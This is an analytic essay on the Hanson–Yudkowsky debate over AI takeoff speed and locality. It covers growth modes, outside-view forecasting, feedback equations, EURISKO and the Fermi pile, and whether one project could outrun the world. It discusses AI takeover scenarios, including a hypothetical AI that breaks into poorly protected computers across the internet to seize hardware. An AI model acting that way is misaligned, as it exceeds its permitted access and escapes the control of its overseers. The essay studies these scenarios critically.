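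Hanson wrote that machines able to do most important mental tasks "as well as humans do" would be enough for this growth. They would not have to be smarter than people or redesign themselves. No single project would have to pull ahead either, because machine workers would enter every industry and most improvements would come from the many people and firms using them. Hanson therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky much less about speed than about where the growth would happen. He thought that even in a global takeoff, human wages might eventually fall below what people need to live on.

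The argument makes a large speedup plausible, but it does not show that the economy would double within weeks. In the growth paper, Hanson wrote that formal models of machine labour gave doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less". In 1998 he had warned that physical processes could become bottlenecks once computing was fast. Machine workers would remove the shortage of labour, but mining ore, shipping it and building factories would still take time.

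Another idea in the growth paper also points to slower growth. Hanson suggested that a new growth mode should exist on a small scale, already growing at its future speed, long before it affects the total. He gave science as a possible example, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the economy still took about a century to double. If computers are today's equivalent, their record suggests that the economy will eventually double every one or two years.

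Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* uses a similar comparison to arrive at a doubling time of about one year. The essay also objects to jumps of constant size, because if every era lasts for a similar number of doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, infinitely many eras fit into a finite time. It proposes instead that the jumps shrink by a factor of four, from 250 to 60 to 15, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one. Hanson did not expect an endless series either, since physical limits would stop it. In his preferred fit, the three jumps are about 150-fold, 250-fold and 145-fold, so they do not decline steadily. But with so few jumps on record, a forecaster can fit almost any trend to them.

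### How good the pattern is

Most versions of the argument have economic data for only two transitions, to farming and to industry. In a LessWrong comment, Brian Holtz asked how anyone could assume from two cases that there was a coherent series that would continue. Ege Erdil, who had posted a model of such transitions, replied that one cannot assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. His reply is a good defence of making a rough forecast, but it doesn't justify a range as narrow as a week to a month.

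Hanson's fit for the whole hunting era depends on only his two substituted population estimates and the start of DeLong's later series. In these figures, the population grows from ten thousand to about four million over two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings, or one roughly every quarter of a million years. The geneticists behind the earliest estimate had found only that they could not reject steady exponential growth. Long stagnation broken by bursts of growth could give the same two endpoints. The figure for the earlier era of brain growth is even less comparable, because it measures the size of the largest animal brains rather than the size of an economy.

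The recent numbers are also uncertain. DeLong thought that ordinary statistics understate progress because they miss the value of new kinds of goods. To correct for this, he multiplied growth in output per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, which he said he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Hanson used this corrected series. A factor of four is two doublings, so the correction accounts for two of the ten doublings Hanson counted for industry. If the correction is spread evenly over two centuries, removing it lengthens a 15-year doubling time to nearly 18 years. This changes the forecast by only a few days or weeks.

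A more serious possibility is that there are no separate modes. Roodman (2020) fitted a statistical model to world product since 10,000 BC in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, subject to random shocks. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. The model fits less well in the nineteenth century, when growth rose faster than predicted, and in recent decades, when growth stayed steady. The nineteenth-century surge gives some support to Hanson's separate modes, since a smooth curve would miss a sudden change from one to another.

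If growth follows a curve like Roodman's, there is no typical jump to extrapolate, though the curve itself goes to infinity. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a Coefficient Giving essay on the same work, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation but says it is impossible to be sure that the current one will. Hanson's model and Roodman's therefore both allow for far faster growth, but Roodman's gives no reason to expect a doubling time of weeks in particular.

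### The outside view and the weak inside view

Yudkowsky's objection would stand even if the data were perfect. He did not think past growth was the right thing to extrapolate.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had first argued about this in 2005. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguish an inside view, in which a forecaster imagines how a particular case will unfold, from an outside view, which uses the statistics of similar past cases. People who take the inside view tend to be too optimistic about their plans. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether futurists overestimated technical change for the same reason. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that there "*is* no outside view of when AI will arrive", because no past situation was similar enough. He had given several dates himself a few years earlier, but by 2005 he thought anyone who gave one was in trouble.

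In June 2008 Hanson presented his growth forecast as an outside view. In *Outside View of Singularity* he warned that people would make excuses for treating the next singularity as an exception, as they had once explained why the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies.

Yudkowsky (2008) answered with a dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato argues that life must come from death, since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking. His opponent objects that life might just as well resemble a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Plato replies that pointing out differences is only a way of avoiding the outside view. The dialogue is unfair to Hanson, who had at least fitted a model to numbers, but it identifies a real weakness of the method, which gives a forecaster no way to decide which past cases are similar.

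Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, explained when he would trust each method. Engineers who understand every part of a moon rocket can calculate its path before anyone has flown one. Someone estimating how long a textbook will take to write should look at how long other textbooks took, because the task is familiar and authors are optimistic. Yudkowsky thought neither method worked for something new that was produced by different causes. In that case, he thought the best one could do was to think through the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence was lopsided, which he called the weak inside view.

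Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an example of a trend that can hold for decades and still break when its causes change. The trend is the work of human engineers, whose brains ran at the same speed throughout the period the data cover. If better minds that think a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up. He would not say by how much, but he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

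In June, Yudkowsky had applied the same reasoning to Hanson's growth curves. "You are drawing the wrong graph," he wrote. He wanted to plot the quality of the designs that come out against the amount of intelligent work that goes in, rather than output against time, because a self-improving AI would feed its designs back into that work. He also thought it absurd to predict the same doubling time whatever the next innovation was. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he argued that a self-improving AI would not be limited to doubling the economy once a month.

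Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He had averaged over the possible causes of the next jump, without claiming that every cause would have the same effect. This answers the charge of absurdity. But an average is most useful to someone who does not know the cause, and Hanson had argued in print that same month that the cause would probably be machine labour. He could have estimated the effect of machine labour directly, and the formal models he cited tended to give slower growth than his average.

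### Whose abstractions

In November Hanson rejected the choice between shallow analogies and deep causes in "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He argued that every forecast ignores some details and keeps others, and that the right details depend on the question. Someone predicting how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head, while someone deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. Its colour is irrelevant to both but matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Hanson claimed that economists' ideas about growth and innovation were the right abstractions for machine intelligence and that thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on ideas of his own that few others had used.

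Yudkowsky answered that all the hammer examples involve examining the hammer itself, rather than predicting what it will do by grouping it with other things, as Hanson did with farming, industry and AI. Deciding that those three belong together already requires a view about causes.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why farming mattered. Hanson counted it as a transition because it made the economy grow faster. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, accepted that it was a watershed, but mainly because settled farmers traded repeatedly, kept records of their debts and so invented writing. He thought that a hundred times as many people had probably not produced a hundred times as much useful thought.

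Yudkowsky later called this sort of disagreement "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he recounts how a LessWrong writer and Hanson both took an outside view of the singularity but chose different reference classes. The LessWrong writer put it among beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly have a success rate of zero. Hanson put it among growth transitions and predicted one within a century.

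Hanson's claim to have used tested ideas is only partly right. Economists had tested their theories mostly on industrial economies over a century or two. The idea of a series of growth modes with jumps of similar size was Hanson's own, and in the growth paper he wrote that nobody seemed to have modelled history that way before. When he applied more standard growth theory to the question in 1998, he found a quick jump unlikely. In a later post, which *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) quotes, Hanson advised people to insist that new abstractions "first show their value nearby" before using them on distant things. His own model had passed one such test, the forecast from 1900, but only in the version he liked less.

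Yudkowsky's method did worse on this standard because it had no comparable test. Hanson told him that if he could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he had better have some other data. Yudkowsky replied that he needed a close fit to history to predict a doubling time, but not to answer an easy question, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period. He considered it similarly easy to answer whether AI would fall into the narrow range that allows a smooth, soft takeoff, but how narrow that range is depends on numbers he did not have. It is reasonable to conclude that faster minds would speed things up, but that conclusion fits both an AI that takes over in a weekend and an economy that takes five years to grow a million-fold.

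Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of exponentials did not continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, so it would be "only one or two bits of surprise". On the same day, he put the chance of a foom at less than 1 percent. For both estimates to hold, the chance of a foom must stay below about 2 to 4 percent even if the historical pattern fails. The pattern cannot justify such a low estimate for the case in which it fails, so Hanson needed separate grounds for thinking that one project would not outrun everybody else.

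## Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky expected the historical pattern to break because it came entirely from inventors that could not redesign themselves. Evolution produced brains but kept working in much the same way, and people built civilisations with the brains they already had. An AI that rewrote its own design would be the first inventor to improve the mechanism it invents with. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the ebook's version of his June 2008 post, outlines this argument. He added most of the detail between 21 November and 5 December.

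### Small targets and a protected level

Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for anything that regularly hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Working cars are one such target. Shuffling a car's parts at random will almost certainly not produce a vehicle, or even a cart, because so few of the possible arrangements work. Natural selection produces organisms that reproduce well, while human intelligence produces things that people want. The less likely a result would be by chance, the more optimization power it took to produce.

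Yudkowsky then separated what a design process produces, the object level, from the process itself, the meta level. In biology, cats and butterflies belong to the object level. The meta level is the cycle of mutation, recombination and selection, which is far simpler than a cat. A cat's brain also solves problems, but what it learns disappears when the cat dies, and a beaver that can build a dam can't work out how to build a hive. Humans were the first animals able to design almost anything and pass on their designs for others to improve. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

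In both cases the meta level hardly changes. Genes do not change how natural selection works, with rare exceptions such as sex, which added recombination. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky therefore called the meta level "protected". He accepted that writing and the scientific method had improved human thinking, but he thought they contributed little compared with the brain itself. He argued that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would accomplish little, and that no known training turns a randomly chosen person into Einstein. He compared history to a search in which someone leaps from island to island. In this comparison "the jumper doesn't change its legs", but the search can still speed up because good islands tend to lie near better ones.

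Evolution also had little chance to improve itself. A mutation spreads only if it helps its carriers within a generation or two, so even if sex speeds up evolution in the long run, that can't be why sex spread. Yudkowsky concluded that changes to the meta level, meaning changes to how evolution itself works, might be rare in the fossil record without being difficult or unimportant.

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", his post of 1 December, he divided the work behind any invention into five levels:

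| Level | What it covers | In human history |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | whatever designs the mind | natural selection, roughly constant |
| Cognitive | the mind's own algorithms | roughly constant for ten thousand years |
| Metaknowledge | methods of discovery, such as science | improved by people |
| Knowledge | facts and theories, such as how gravity works | improved by people |
| Object | a particular problem, such as a bridge | solved by people |

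An AI that writes a chess program is working on the bottom level, as a human programmer would be. It could likewise be asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it uses the old method in its own thinking, it can install the new one and become better at its next task, which may be another improvement to itself. Its work at the bottom level then does what natural selection did at the top level.

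### Hanson's test against the historical record

Yudkowsky had written that changes such as sex and science began new epochs in which "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson treated this as a theory of growth and tested it in a reply called "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took it to predict that growth would speed up most when a new kind of optimizer appeared, first natural selection and then human culture. Changes to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have had the next largest effects, and ordinary inventions the smallest.

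The fossil record does not fit this ranking well. Hanson listed its main dramatic events as the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), single cells with nuclei (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction in such cells (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). At most two of the five changed how evolution works, and the start of human culture is far less noticeable in the record than any of them. Hanson admitted that the record was too poor for a strict test.

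Hanson thought the last three transitions allowed a clearer test of Yudkowsky's argument. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry raised the growth rate by similar factors, although only the first brought a new kind of optimizer. Hanson also disputed that writing had caused farming and that scientific thinking had caused industry. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help them farm, so writing was more plausibly a result of farming than its cause. He thought farming began when people finally knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. An AI might therefore gain full access to its own design and still lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

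Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his post. He argued that population and output were poor measures of optimization. If a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better, and the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves may replace the old ones while the total number of wolves falls. He preferred to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He also denied that an invention's effect depended only on its meta level. An ordinary invention could have a huge effect if it opened the way to many others, and little had changed at the meta level between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans. His thesis was that people should look at how much had happened without recursion and then imagine adding it.

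This answer protects the theory from Hanson's test, but it also removes most of the support the theory could get from history. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speedup if past speedups had no particular connection with such changes. He conceded that meta-level changes might be larger on average than other innovations. Yudkowsky had to rely mainly on the argument from the feedback loop itself.

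### Feedback as an equation

Yudkowsky explained the loop with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. In symbols, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is the number of years. If the owner buys more bonds with the payments, the rate of growth depends on how much has already accumulated:

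d*y*/d*t* = *my*

The solution is exponential growth, *y* = e^(*mt*), multiplied by the owner's starting amount. Yudkowsky gave the example of $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest, with 80 percent of the interest reinvested. The money grows by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 17 years. His general method was to replace a process in which progress depends on time, *y* = *f*(*t*), with one in which the rate of progress depends on what the process has already achieved, d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*). He had sent this last equation to the Extropians list in 1998.

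A single improvement does not create a strong feedback loop. "Sustained Strong Recursion" gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. He spends the $500 each year and thinks he has discovered compound interest, but his income has risen only once, to $100,500, and will stay there. Yudkowsky suggested testing whether a feedback loop is strong by adding something to the accumulated total and seeing whether growth speeds up.

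Yudkowsky considered the example of Intel, whose engineers already used computers to design chips. He guessed that with ten-year-old computers, the time it took chips to double in power might rise from eighteen months to nineteen, and that with computers from ten years in the future, it might fall to seventeen. If so, computers helped the engineers, but something else limited their progress.

Yudkowsky next imagined that the engineers were themselves emulated people running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The second takes another eighteen months of their own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only nine months pass outside. The third takes four and a half months. The intervals add up to three years, by which time the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it left out the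 most interesting possibility, smarter minds rather than faster ones. He wanted only to show how a strong loop differs from a weak one.

Hanson complained that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. He also thought such loops were common. Better transport, for example, lets more people trade, which allows more specialisation, including in transport itself, and so transport improves again. Growth does not usually accelerate as a result. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a new loop, in which the end of a chain of optimization feeds back into the design of the optimizer near its start. His definition distinguishes a self-rewriting AI from better transport, but it doesn't show that the AI's loop is stronger. That depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

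### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky argued that when an optimizer improves itself, its progress should "either flatline or blow up". Steady progress between these extremes would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole. His evidence was that constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, while roughly constant brains had improved technology exponentially or faster. He did not see how feeding the second process back into the first could produce a soft takeoff.

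Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations to describe a real AI, and he gave no values for them. But a simple model, not his own, can test whether the middle course is as narrow as he thought. Let d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵖ, where *y* is the AI's ability and starts at 1. The exponent *p* sets how strongly present ability affects further progress. A *p* of 0.5 is the square-root case that he left out in 1998. When *p* is 1.5, an AI four times as able improves eight times as fast.

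| *p* | *y* at *t* = 1 | *y* at *t* = 2 | Time needed for each new doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | about 41 percent longer than the last |
| 1 | about 2.7 | about 7.4 | always the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | about 29 percent shorter than the last |

With *p* at 0.5, growth slows but never stops, and by *t* = 20 ability has reached 121 times its starting value. The claim that ability will "flatline or blow up" is therefore too strong. Ability levels off only if there is a ceiling, for example because the AI runs out of possible improvements. Diminishing returns, in which each gain is harder than the last, do not create a ceiling.

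A soft takeoff does not require perfectly steady doubling, which Yudkowsky was right to consider a special case because it needs *p* to be exactly 1. If *p* is 0.9, ability at *t* = 2 is 6.2, and if *p* is 1.1 it is 9.3, compared with 7.4 for the exact exponential. The three curves are fairly similar over the first few doublings, although the one for 1.1 eventually runs to infinity. The speed of a takeoff also depends on the units of *t*. If one unit is a decade, even the explosive case in the table takes twenty years. If one unit is a day, the slowing case could overtake human ability within a week.

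Recent models have the same dividing line. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth slows when the combined returns to AI research are below one, settles at a constant rate when they equal one, and goes to infinity in finite time when they exceed one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that diminishing returns alone cannot halt progress in the standard models. It also notes that a runaway process settles into exponential growth at machine speed if every round of improvement needs some minimum time.

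In a discussion with Hanson, Yudkowsky acknowledged that feedback did not always cause an explosion. He even said that with sublinear returns, which grow less than proportionally, progress would be slower with feedback than without it. This is not generally true. If progress without feedback follows the square root of time, his recipe gives the square-root case again, which is much faster than progress without feedback but still does not explode.

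Yudkowsky had a better version of the keyhole argument, based on human timescales. He argued that an AI would improve either so slowly that people would call it stuck or so fast that they would call it a foom. Takeoffs lasting between one year and a hundred span only two powers of ten, while the speeds at which machines might improve themselves could span many more. If the speed were drawn at random from that range, a takeoff at a human pace would be unlikely.

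But an AI would not start at a random speed. Yudkowsky himself expected programmers to improve it until it could take over the work. *Why AI may not foom*, a later essay on LessWrong, estimates the speed at that point. Suppose that after eighty years of research an AI becomes as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. In its first year it would do one more year's worth of research, adding about 1.25 percent to the total. At that rate its software would take more than half a century to double in quality. The estimate assumes that the AI gets no extra hardware and that quality grows in proportion to the research done. Yudkowsky disputed the second assumption. Still, the estimate shows that an AI could match its makers without immediately becoming far more capable than they are.

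Hanson thought the method was suspect. He imagined a company telling investors that its sales either hardly grow or grow explosively in almost every mathematical model of demand, so even a small chance of explosive growth makes the investment worthwhile. Investors should ignore this pitch, because few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Being able to write down a model of explosive growth is little evidence that such growth will happen. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google did exist, and that he expected most AI designs to fail. Hanson's point was that explosive growth is rare, so this is a fair reply only to someone who thinks it is impossible.

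### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy came from the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, and *k* is the average number of these that split another atom. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated that *k* would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

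On 2 December Fermi had a neutron-absorbing control rod pulled out in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off several times, as he had predicted. In the afternoon he ordered the rod out by another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. With *k* at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing roughly 16,000-fold.

At a *k* of 0.9994, one neutron leads to a total of about 1,700, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the number keeps growing until something intervenes. The pile therefore behaved very differently with 57 layers than with 56, and Yudkowsky drew the lesson that a small, smooth change in a process can make a sudden difference to the result.

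The analogy is good evidence that thresholds can be sharp, but it does not establish how fast things happen beyond them. *Why AI may not foom* objects that the two-minute doubling time is no guide to how long an AI would need for a round of improvements. Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports this objection. He wrote that in a nuclear accident where the neutrons released immediately are enough to sustain the reaction, output can double in a tenth of a second with the same *k* of 1.0006. That is 1,200 times faster than in Fermi's pile.

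Yudkowsky also pointed out that neutrons do the same thing over and over, whereas an AI has to invent a new improvement each time. He therefore expected *k* to be an average over an uneven series of discoveries. But this difference matters more than he allowed. Fermi's pile used up almost none of its uranium in 28 minutes, so *k* did not fall. An AI that makes its easiest improvements first is left with harder ones, so its *k* could start above one and then drop below it.

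### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat's EURISKO was the nearest thing to an experiment. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could modify others, including themselves. One of its original heuristics was to investigate extreme cases, and it moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat used it to design computer chips, and also to design fleets for the space-war game Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a human before. According to Yudkowsky, Lenat said most of the intellectual effort had gone into finding a way to write the heuristics so that they could change one another without constantly breaking.

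Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and in one sense more recursive than evolution or humanity. Yet even with Lenat weeding out bad heuristics, its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones (in Yudkowsky's terms, *k* was below one), and eventually Lenat could get no further with it. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, and it started far below human intelligence.

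He used a simpler program, an optimizing compiler, to show how such a process can stall. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster. Suppose that one runs on its own code and becomes 20 percent faster. The extra speed gives it time to find a few more savings on the next pass, but it never gets better at finding new kinds of improvement. It might then be 24 percent faster than at first, then 24.8 percent, and it would never get beyond 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2.

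These examples show that access to one's own code is not enough. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the related point that a few generations of improvement in current systems do not imply sustained acceleration. Yudkowsky's diagnosis is plausible but depends on an untested belief that a more intelligent EURISKO would have kept improving.

Lenat, by contrast, concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that their architecture mattered less than AI researchers believed. This led him to build Cyc from hand-entered facts. Hanson thought that anyone who admired EURISKO that much should take its creator's conclusion seriously. If knowledge is the bottleneck, an AI gains little by rewriting its architecture, and the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky described becomes less likely.

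Yudkowsky replied that Cyc did not contain real knowledge, because replacing all its English words with random symbols would leave only a little mathematics and logic, whereas a chess computer would play as well as before. Hanson answered that people would also be unable to hold a conversation if someone replaced every word they spoke or heard. Yudkowsky had a good case against Cyc in particular, but knowledge could still be important even if Cyc stored it poorly. An AI could need both a better architecture and a great deal of learning, and rewriting its code would quickly provide only the better architecture.

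### From chimpanzee to human

Hanson still held, as he had in 1998, that inventors take the easy gains first. He expected that even brain emulations would quickly become many times cheaper to run, after which further savings would be much harder to find. Yudkowsky thought the evolution of the human brain was evidence against such a slowdown.

A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. It is three times as large as expected for a typical primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex is six times as large. Yudkowsky argued that these differences are modest for a species that can make things a thousand times as impressive. Evolution also did not seem to slow down as it approached the human level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He concluded that evolution, a blind search, had met no diminishing returns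 up to at least the human level, and that a designer with insight should do better.

He also suggested, more tentatively, that general intelligence may have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in place. If so, an AI might go from unimpressive to astonishing after a few final changes. But he recognised that a cascade could also explain the evidence, with better understanding of others leading to better self-understanding, then to language, and so on. A few million years left plenty of time for this, so he said the evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold.

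Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns, and asked whether any published research supported the claim. Yudkowsky knew of none. Yudkowsky's comparison also confuses a brain's abilities with what a culture has accumulated. *Why AI may not foom* points out that hunter-gatherers, who have modern brains, cannot make things a thousand times as impressive as a chimpanzee's. Much of the difference came later, through the sharing of knowledge, which Hanson considered the main source of growth. People also picked out the human line afterwards because it had done so well, while chimpanzees had the same few million years without making similar gains.

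Yudkowsky's reply about timing was stronger. He asked why easy improvements, if they run out, should do so at or just below the human level rather than far above it. Human brains are what evolution had reached when people began to ask the question, so there is no obvious reason for a limit there. This makes it likely that AI can go well beyond human ability, but it does not show how quickly, because improvements can become harder long before they run out.

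### Spare hardware and serial speed

An AI might also get a large boost without improving its design, by gaining access to resources it could not reach before. Yudkowsky called a supply of such resources an overhang. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take another fifty years. It then breaks into poorly protected computers all over the internet, or earns enough money to rent more processors.

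The benefit depends on how well the AI can use the extra machines. Yudkowsky thought a crude program might gain very little, but an AI somewhere between a chess computer and a human might work ten times as fast with ten thousand times the hardware. That would cut its fifty-year plan to five years, which is still a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff would also require the boost to push the AI over a threshold. Yudkowsky thought it might, because every later improvement to the software would apply to all the new machines. A successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas human ancestors took about five million years to evolve brains five times as large.

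Yudkowsky suspected a second overhang in the speed of individual chips. A processor in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron performed one or two hundred. As in 2001, he thought much of the brain's parallel work only made up for its slow parts, so a medium-sized cluster with the right design might think much faster than a person. He even suspected that a desktop computer from 1996 could support a mind about as formidable as a human one, though he said he had no real numbers to back this up.

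A processor's clock ticks at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but this doesn't mean an AI would think that much faster than a person. A processor performs only a few operations at each step, while billions of neurons work at the same time. How much faster an AI could think depends on how much of the brain's parallel work it could do without, and nobody knew that in 2008. If it could do without most of that work, the first working design could have thought far faster than its makers from the start.

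### Single insights

Yudkowsky's remaining source of sudden progress was insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus did this for physics. A person who understands addition can add any numbers, but evolution can rarely produce such general abilities. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers, until they can handle so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive.

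Hanson agreed that such insights existed but thought that very few were large. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one group build something vastly better. He thought that minds, like cities, work because a great many details are right. Software, unlike a city, can be copied and tested thousands of times a day, but this makes small improvements faster and does not require a great insight.

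Insights also fit badly with the feedback equations. Yudkowsky noted that nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus that is twice as powerful, and then three times. A single insight is more like the man's one bond than like compound interest, unless it makes further insights easier to find. Yudkowsky thought that understanding AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook would have this effect. An AI with that understanding could take over its programmers' work completely, and he expected the real foom to begin at about that point.

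On 3 December he allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this unlikely. But it would count against his argument if they then kept pushing it smoothly past the level of a very smart human to a mildly superhuman one while it still had no insight into its own workings.

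## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

An AI could improve itself quickly and still not pull ahead if its competitors improved just as quickly. Yudkowsky noticed that most people who rejected his scenario doubted that it would be fast, whereas Hanson doubted that it would be local. Near the end of the exchange, Hanson also called locality "the real sticking point".

Hanson put the chance of a sudden, unannounced takeover by a single hand-coded AI at less than 1 percent, and he attributed an estimate of 10 percent or more to Yudkowsky. These are the debate's best-known numbers. Yudkowsky replied that the idea was Good's rather than his own, and did not comment on the figure. Hanson's estimate excludes brain emulations, which he thought would probably come first, and any takeoff that the rest of the world could see coming.

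Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, took his side in a post for Econlib (2013). Caplan thought a superintelligence, if one came at all, would arrive gradually and in many places. His reasons were that clever people do not make themselves cleverer and that self-reinforcing processes level off. These reasons concern how far a mind can improve itself and don't show that its rivals would keep up.

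### A company that keeps its tools to itself

In his opening post, Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist with a business plan from a company called UberTool, which believes it has found an especially good set of tools for improving one another. The company plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use each one to make the next, and come into the open only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Tools can improve one another in a circle, as when A improves B, B improves C, C improves D and D improves A. If the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set can improve very fast for a while. Hanson thought such bursts usually ended quickly, and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool's plan had even a tiny chance of working.

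The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

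Yudkowsky's first reaction was "With a mouse?" After reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, he found the comparison more reasonable but still thought the feedback loop was far too weak. Engelbart could make it easier to cut and paste text, but he couldn't change the parts of the brain that think of good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. A small team also gets most of the advances it uses from outside. If it produces only 1 percent of them, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its total progress by half a percent.

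Yudkowsky therefore agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to be UberTool. He thought the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work the outside world was doing. This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it makes the claim about AI more demanding. Besides being good at improving AI, an AI has to do nearly all the work its own progress depends on, including any now done at chip makers and in other laboratories.

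### What makes a lead grow or shrink

Hanson next listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, whether the product is a lawnmower or an AI. These are the ones that mattered most in the debate:

| Factor | Effect on the leader's advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpy design | larger | Quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| Cumulative advantage | larger | Each win makes the next one easier |
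| Resources that are cheap to seize | larger | The first to take them gets further ahead |
| Legal barriers | larger | They can stop rivals from sharing information and parts |
| Leaks of information | smaller | Rivals copy the best design |
| Shared standards | smaller | Rivals can understand and use what leaks |
| Dependence on one another | smaller | A winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains |
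| Number of competitors | mixed | The best is closer to the second best but further above the average |

Hanson thought information leaks explained most of the difference in how much the first movers gained in past transitions. The form of life we know seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over everyone else. He thought shared standards had made information leak more easily over time, and took this as a good sign for the future.

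Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. The most important was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

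Yudkowsky had two historical takeovers in mind. One began with the first molecule that copied itself, which had no competitors because nothing else was carrying out any kind of search. Errors in copying produced better copiers, and everything alive today descends from that molecule. The other was by humans, who surpassed all other animals. His "Surprised by Brains" includes a dialogue set before civilisation in which a sceptic insists that chimpanzees will share in whatever humans achieve, because they have 95 percent of their genes in common with us and even a worse worker can gain from trade. The sceptic's opponent answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution could ever be worth.

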